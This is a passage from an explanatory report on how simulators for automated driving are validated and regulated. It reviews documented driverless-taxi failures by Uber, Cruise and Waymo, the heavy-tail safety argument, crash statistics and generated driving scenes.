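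Comparing simulated and real paths, as well as passes and failures, might have given a warning, but not a dependable one. No single limit on the path difference would have separated the trustworthy simulations from the others. In the easy situation, the camera system's simulated and real paths differed by 0.53 metres, which could have prompted questions. The depth-sensor system's paths differed by only 0.31 metres there, but its simulation missed all the failures in the hard situation. Mixed reality had almost the same path difference, 0.30 metres, in the hard camera runs, and its results were right.

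Comparing two simulators doesn't establish that either matches the road, as Lambertenghi and colleagues stress in their mapping. The simulators can agree because both are right or because both leave out the same effect, such as spray. Agreement is more informative if different teams built them from different data. Cases where they disagree are useful candidates for the next track test.

Statistics can make better use of an imperfect simulator. The mapping mentions Sim2Val, a method that corrects simulated results using pairs of real and simulated tests. The general idea is

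corrected average = R + c × (S − P),

where R is the real average in the paired tests, P is the simulated average in the same tests, S is the simulated average over all scenarios, and c is a weight. If real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9, the best weight makes 40 pairs about as informative as 210 real tests without a simulator. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 53. But the 40 pairs have to be a random sample of the scenarios. If none of them involved spray, the corrected average would still leave it out.

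### What the regulators rely on

Regulators first limit a simulator's scope, rather than claim that a few track tests prove it right everywhere. The manufacturer must list its validation scenarios and each parameter's limits, and the assessment defines the envelope within which the simulator may be used. This would stop the taxi manufacturer from quietly using a simulator validated at 30 km/h for closing speeds of 60 km/h. But it would not reveal that a condition such as spray was missing from the list of parameters, because a wet road at 30 km/h would appear to lie inside the envelope.

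The regulation requires manufacturers to add missing scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and they can derive these from data or expert knowledge. The parameters of critical scenarios should cover reasonably foreseeable values, not just those already in databases. This requirement is close to the definition of a foreseeable condition and stricter than Article 10 of the AI Act, but it still depends on somebody thinking of the condition.

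The authority, or a technical service acting for it, then independently examines the documents and runs targeted spot checks and tests of its own. A wet-road cut-in test that the manufacturer had not prepared for could reveal the missing spray. A handful of such tests cannot cover 1,944 combinations, so the authority would learn most by testing where the simulator's assumptions look weakest. The EU approach requires the manufacturer to write those assumptions down.

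Finally, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles in service and report on their safety. Monitoring can reveal conditions that nobody foresaw, but it is slow to detect rare harm. Until recently, EU rules limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours in a year, they would accumulate 4.5 million hours and, at the regulation's indicative rate, cause 0.45 deaths on average. A design twice as dangerous would cause 0.9 on average, and would have a 41% chance of causing none that year.

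Near-collisions and sudden braking are more frequent than collisions and give an earlier signal. Engineers can also replay each event in the simulator to see whether the simulator would have predicted it. These replays are probably the most valuable use of monitoring for measuring the reality gap, because they give new pairs of real and simulated results in conditions that nobody selected, although the public bears the risk while the data accumulate.

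The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since allowed cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. The cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h while parking themselves, and they must avoid colliding with anyone or anything in their path, including anything that suddenly cuts in. Low speed makes the simulator's errors smaller, as the table of closing speeds shows.

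The tests for these cars use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a test with it can't show whether the car would detect a smaller child. An authority can require additional scenarios, and this definition is a good reason to do so.

None of these measures shows how far a validated result extends. That may be unavoidable, because the answer depends on the simulator, the driving system and the kind of error. Regulators could still require manufacturers to predict the simulator's error in some untested scenarios and then run those scenarios on the track. Repeated accurate predictions would be much better evidence than close agreement in scenarios the engineers had already used to adjust the models.

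### Simulators that produce training data

The EU credibility assessment covers simulators that manufacturers use to validate an automated driving system, but not those used only to generate training data. The AI Act's data requirements don't apply directly to road vehicles either. A manufacturer could therefore train a pedestrian detector on crude simulated images without having to assess the simulator under these rules, provided the finished vehicle passed its tests.

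This makes some sense, because a test simulator has to give the same result as the road, whereas a training simulator has to produce a better driving system and can do so with unrealistic data. Developers may give cars strange colours so that a network learns to ignore colour, just as the fusion team varied its plasma properties. A training simulator should be judged by whether adding its data improves performance on separate real data, particularly under the simulated conditions.

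Training and testing a network in the same simulator can hide the simulator's errors, as with the reactor and insulin networks. The camera network in the model-car experiment was trained on real images, and it failed in simulation partly because the simulated images differed from them. If the researchers had trained it on simulated images, it would probably have passed the simulated tests without driving any better on the real track.

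Here too, the remedy is to test on an independent simulator and on real data kept out of training. The manufacturer should also trace the origin of the simulated scenes, because a training simulator and a test simulator built from the same recorded drives can both lack the same conditions. Companies that generate scenes with neural networks may build both simulators this way.

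## Road conditions that driverless taxis failed to handle

Simulators and test tracks include only the conditions that somebody thought of, so driverless cars still meet new ones on public roads. Several of their failures in the United States are publicly documented in detail, because investigators examined them or the company had to file a recall notice. The records suggest that most of these failures had causes other than missing training data. In several cases the car had sensed the hazard and then followed a bad rule, and in another the car sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer.

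### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supervising the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded.

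| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
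| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software discarded her earlier positions every time it changed her classification, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways into the car's lane. It also assigned no goal, such as reaching the far side of the road, to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

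The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

An earlier prediction would have left enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it build up over 1.4 seconds. Even so, the car could have stopped within about 42 metres, or 62 metres if it had first suppressed braking for a second.

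Jaywalking was foreseeable. NTSB notes that pedestrians "regularly cross streets outside a crosswalk", and the city had put up signs beside this stretch of road telling people not to. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The design was missing a requirement, and the rules on tracking and braking made the problem worse. A shortage of training images of people wheeling bicycles may have contributed to the changing classifications, but the recorded sequence can't establish that. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which needs no new data.

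### A pedestrian under the car

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi could not stop in time and hit her too. Autoblog (2023) reports that the taxi then pulled over, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her 20 feet.

Moving out of traffic is a sensible default after a minor collision, except when somebody may be under the car. Cruise said its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes the company's warning in a document on its investigation of Cruise. The warning was that the fault could recur with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV".

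The exact sequence, with two vehicles and one victim, is rare. But emergency workers know that people can end up beneath vehicles, so the need to stay put after hitting a person was foreseeable. The record therefore supports the conclusion that the car followed a bad planning rule, based on a wrong assessment of the collision. It doesn't include the reason for the wrong assessment, and the cause field in Cruise's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, contains only the letters "NR". Cruise may have had too few examples of such collisions, or it may have chosen sensors or thresholds poorly.

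### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Learner drivers study this rule, so the condition was foreseeable. Yet in September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to drive past school buses after stopping or slowing for them.

Waymo describes the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' behavior. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was in the bus's way and made the taxi drive on.

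The failure came from a conflict between two planning rules, which an apparently unrelated change exposed. More recordings of school buses would not have settled which rule should take priority, but they could have helped in testing if Waymo had rerun a large set of school-bus encounters on the new version before releasing it.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November to stop them illegally passing school buses, and decided on a recall in December. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and refused a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts.

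Five of the 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, reported to NHTSA happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the violations in January, by which time the district had counted 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

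A photograph from the district in Ekbatani's article shows Waymo testing its software with Austin school buses in December 2025. The caption doesn't establish whether Waymo trained on recordings from these tests. If Waymo did, the training did not prevent the next violation, on 12 January.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), attributes the incident partly to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The taxi was the first oncoming vehicle to stop. It then sent the agent, who was in Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

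The immediate fault was in remote support. Better training data might have let the software recognise the signals without human help, but the preliminary findings don't identify a gap in coverage. They do show that a human backup can misjudge a situation in which the car had correctly stopped.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but violations lead to citations only if somebody catches them. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the buses (Education Week, 2026), and a district without such cameras would record fewer violations. Most US schools also close for much of the summer, when the taxis would encounter fewer school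 buses.

### Dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* Power cuts are foreseeable anywhere, especially in a city that prepares for earthquakes, and California requires drivers to treat a dark signal as a stop sign in every direction.

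In a statement a few days later, Waymo said that its software followed this rule and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote agent first. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited in the road.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 taxis each reach a dark signal after a minute's driving and ask an agent for confirmation every time. Twenty agents who need 30 seconds per request can give 40 answers a minute. Once a queue has formed, each taxi gets an answer only every 7.5 minutes (300 ÷ 40), so it drives for one minute and then waits at a junction for six and a half. If only one taxi met a dark signal, it would wait 30 seconds. If each taxi asked at one signal in ten, the fleet would send fewer than 30 requests a minute and the agents could keep up.

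On Waymo's account, the software had the right rule for dark signals, but remote support and the rule for when to request it failed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The problem depended on how many cars needed help at the same time, so testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed it, and an ODD that lists conditions for a single vehicle would not include it.

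### Flooded roads and closed lanes in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April.

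Flash floods are a well-known danger in Texas. The driverless taxi detected the flooding well enough to slow down, but it should have stopped, so the fault was in its response. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for four years.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The precaution is reasonable, but it relies on predicting where floods will occur, and a flood in an unexpected place would still expose the original fault.

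Of these cases, failures in freeway construction zones come closest to a documented gap in what the software could recognise. In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The wrong priority is a planning fault. Failure to recognise the zone could result from too few training examples, but also from out-of-date maps or poor rules for interpreting cones.

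By 29 June, every driverless Waymo had new software that addressed both causes, but the incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. One car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

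California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped all freeway rides, including those in other states. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state's motor vehicle department stressed that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The new recall covers 4,488 cars and again narrows the ODD, this time by removing freeways. Waymo filed another recall on the same day because its cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. It was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

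### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on it and other standards. ISO 21448 traces these hazards to an insufficient specification, which doesn't require the right behaviour, or to insufficient performance, where the system can't do what the specification requires. It also divides driving scenarios into four areas.

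| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers have considered the scenario and shown that the car copes | Developers know that the car may cause harm |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the car would cause harm |

Developers reduce the known unsafe area by improving the design or by restricting where and when the car operates. To find unknown unsafe scenarios, they can drive on varied roads, randomise simulations, study accidents and monitor the cars in service. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to eliminate either unsafe area.

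"Unknown" refers to what the developers know, so a scenario can be unknown to them and still foreseeable. Residents near the road in Tempe could have told Uber that people crossed it. Scenarios can also move between the areas without any change on the road. Stopped school buses became an unsafe scenario when Waymo released its August 2025 software, but Waymo did not know this until its engineers investigated. Waymo knew in May 2026 that freeway works were unsafe. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, presumably because it judged them safe by then, but the autumn incidents showed that they were not. A list of safe scenarios therefore applies to only one version of the software.

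### Rare conditions that are common together

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing each problem as it turns up may not be enough to make the vehicles safe. Surprises on the road may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of kinds, each extremely rare, together account for much of the risk. The following table compares two simplified cases, with illustrative numbers.

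| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises of all kinds per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Kinds that appear in 100 million test miles | All 10 | About 995 |
| Surprises per million miles after developers fix those | 0 | About 9.9 |

At the start, a tester could not tell the two cases apart by counting surprises. In the first case, testing and fixing eliminates all the surprises. In the second, developers fix nearly a thousand problems and the rate of surprises falls by 1%.

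Many fixes cover more than one kind of surprise, contrary to what Koopman's argument assumes. A car that stops for any solid object in its lane needs no separate training for sofas, ladders and cows. The argument is strongest where the right response depends on recognising what the car has encountered, or where the general response is harmful. Stopping usually avoids a collision, but hundreds of stopped taxis can block a city's streets, and pulling over after a collision can injure someone under the car.

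The recorded failures are weak evidence for a heavy tail of rare conditions, because most of them involved ordinary ones. School buses run every school day, and freeway construction is common enough to have standard signs. Only the Cruise collision seems to have come from a rare condition. The other failures suggest that operators still need to improve on common conditions, which should be easier than handling rare ones because examples are plentiful.

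Rare conditions become more pressing as fleets grow. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. Assuming an average of six miles per trip, its fleet drives 3 million miles a week and would encounter a condition that arises once in 10 million miles about every three weeks. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 830 years.

### The operators' crash record

Operators answer that total harm matters more than individual odd failures, and Waymo's record on total harm is good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, although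 there were too few of these crashes for a precise estimate.

*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites more recent data, collected by Waymo itself over 170 million miles. According to these data, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, or a reduction of about 92%, the same as in the published study. Rivers mentions a company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

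Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, but outsiders can check part of the evidence because US regulators require operators to report crashes. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. The number of crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

The human crash figures in the comparison are estimates. Many drivers never report minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to correct for the missing ones. They can also match the roads and times of day only approximately. The 2025 study covers only surface streets, so it doesn't support claims about freeways.

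Deaths are still too rare to compare driverless taxis with human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from the RAND study, human drivers would cause about 1.9 deaths in 170 million miles. They would have a 16% chance of causing none, so even if driverless taxis caused no deaths over that distance, it would not demonstrate a lower death rate.

These statistics count only crashes, which is their most serious limitation for judging coverage. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus violations or the autumn freeway incidents, so none of them made its crash record worse. A taxi could illegally pass hundreds of school buses before a child stepped out in front of it. Regulators also need to count dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as the illegal passes that cameras on the Austin buses record.

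Driverless taxis in a fleet are more likely than human drivers to make the same error around the same time. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes on one day because they ran the same software. A fleet's average safety record can therefore look excellent until a condition affects many cars at once.

Operators have the stronger argument about average harm on the streets where they have driven so far. Koopman's argument is about the problems that remain after the common ones are fixed, and about whether the average will hold as fleets move to new cities, faster roads and worse weather. Both can be right, because a company can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still lack evidence that its cars will stop for a flood.

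### Generated driving scenes

Companies hope to fill such gaps by generating scenes that nobody has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser light) for imaginary drives. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that generates interactive scenes from written descriptions.

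A world model learns from video to predict what comes next, and can then continue a scene from its own output. Each new image also depends on what the driving software has just done, which allows closed-loop testing. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, so Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings that match the images. Engineers can specify the car's movements, the layout of the road and traffic, and the weather or time of day.

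Other companies have similar systems. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve announced in 2025, generates views from several cameras at once and lets engineers set the positions of other road users. Nvidia's Cosmos models can turn a simple layout of roads and vehicles into many realistic videos with different weather and lighting.

An older method reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from recordings of a real drive. The images are accurate near the recorded route but deteriorate as the simulated car moves away from it. A world model can fill in the missing views. Waymo also claims that Genie 3's broad training lets it create situations that the company's cars have never encountered. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street.

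The claim is plausible for camera images, because the internet has many videos of floods, but less so for lidar. Few of those videos come with lidar measurements, so the network has to infer how flood water reflects a laser from what it learned about other surfaces. If it simulates the water's reflections as those of a solid road or a clear obstacle, the simulated test will be easier or harder than the real one.

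Generated scenes can also have wrong labels because a generating network, unlike a conventional simulator, may leave out a pedestrian that the engineers requested or add one that they did not. Training on the requested positions would then teach the driving software to report a person who is absent or ignore one who is visible. Developers can check the scenes with a separate detector, but it may be least reliable in the unusual conditions they wanted to generate.

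Waymo showed its generated flood about two months before the real one in San Antonio, so the condition was foreseeable. But generating a scene does not specify what the car should do in it. The San Antonio taxi detected the water and kept driving. A much simpler test could have revealed this fault, such as marking the lane ahead as flooded in the planning software's input and checking whether the car stopped.

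### Validating a scene without a recording

Developers have no real measurements to compare with these scenes, but they can test the generator on conditions they have recorded and withheld from it. For example, they could leave all snow out of the driving data used to adapt the network, generate snowy drives, and compare how the same perception software performs on real and generated snow.

Suppose the software detects 90% of pedestrians in real snow and 97% in generated snow, so the generated snow is too easy by seven percentage points. If the same test gives differences of two, four and five points for fog, smoke and low sun, the engineers have a rough idea of how much a generated flood might overstate the detection rate. But even if a flood were a random fifth member of this group, its error would have a one-in-five chance of being larger than the other four, and floods are not a random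 choice, because developers use generated scenes for the conditions that are hardest to record. The original network may also have seen snow in its general video training, so withholding the driving data makes the test only partly independent.

Developers can also validate parts of the generated scene. They could point the car's real sensors at a flooded section of a test track, without driving into it, and compare the lidar readings with the generated ones. They can check that distances in the images match those in the lidar data, and that objects do not vanish when another vehicle briefly hides them. They can also compare the scene with the output of a physics-based simulator built by a different team. None of these checks covers the whole scene, so a manufacturer using the scene as evidence under the EU's credibility assessment would have to justify relying on it beyond the validated conditions.

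The amount of validation a generated scene needs depends on what developers conclude from it. If a failure proves to be a false alarm, engineers lose some time, but the driving software may pass only because the water in the scene was too easy to see. Generated scenes are already useful for finding faults and suggesting missing requirements, but generated miles without a failure are not evidence of safety in the conditions they depict.
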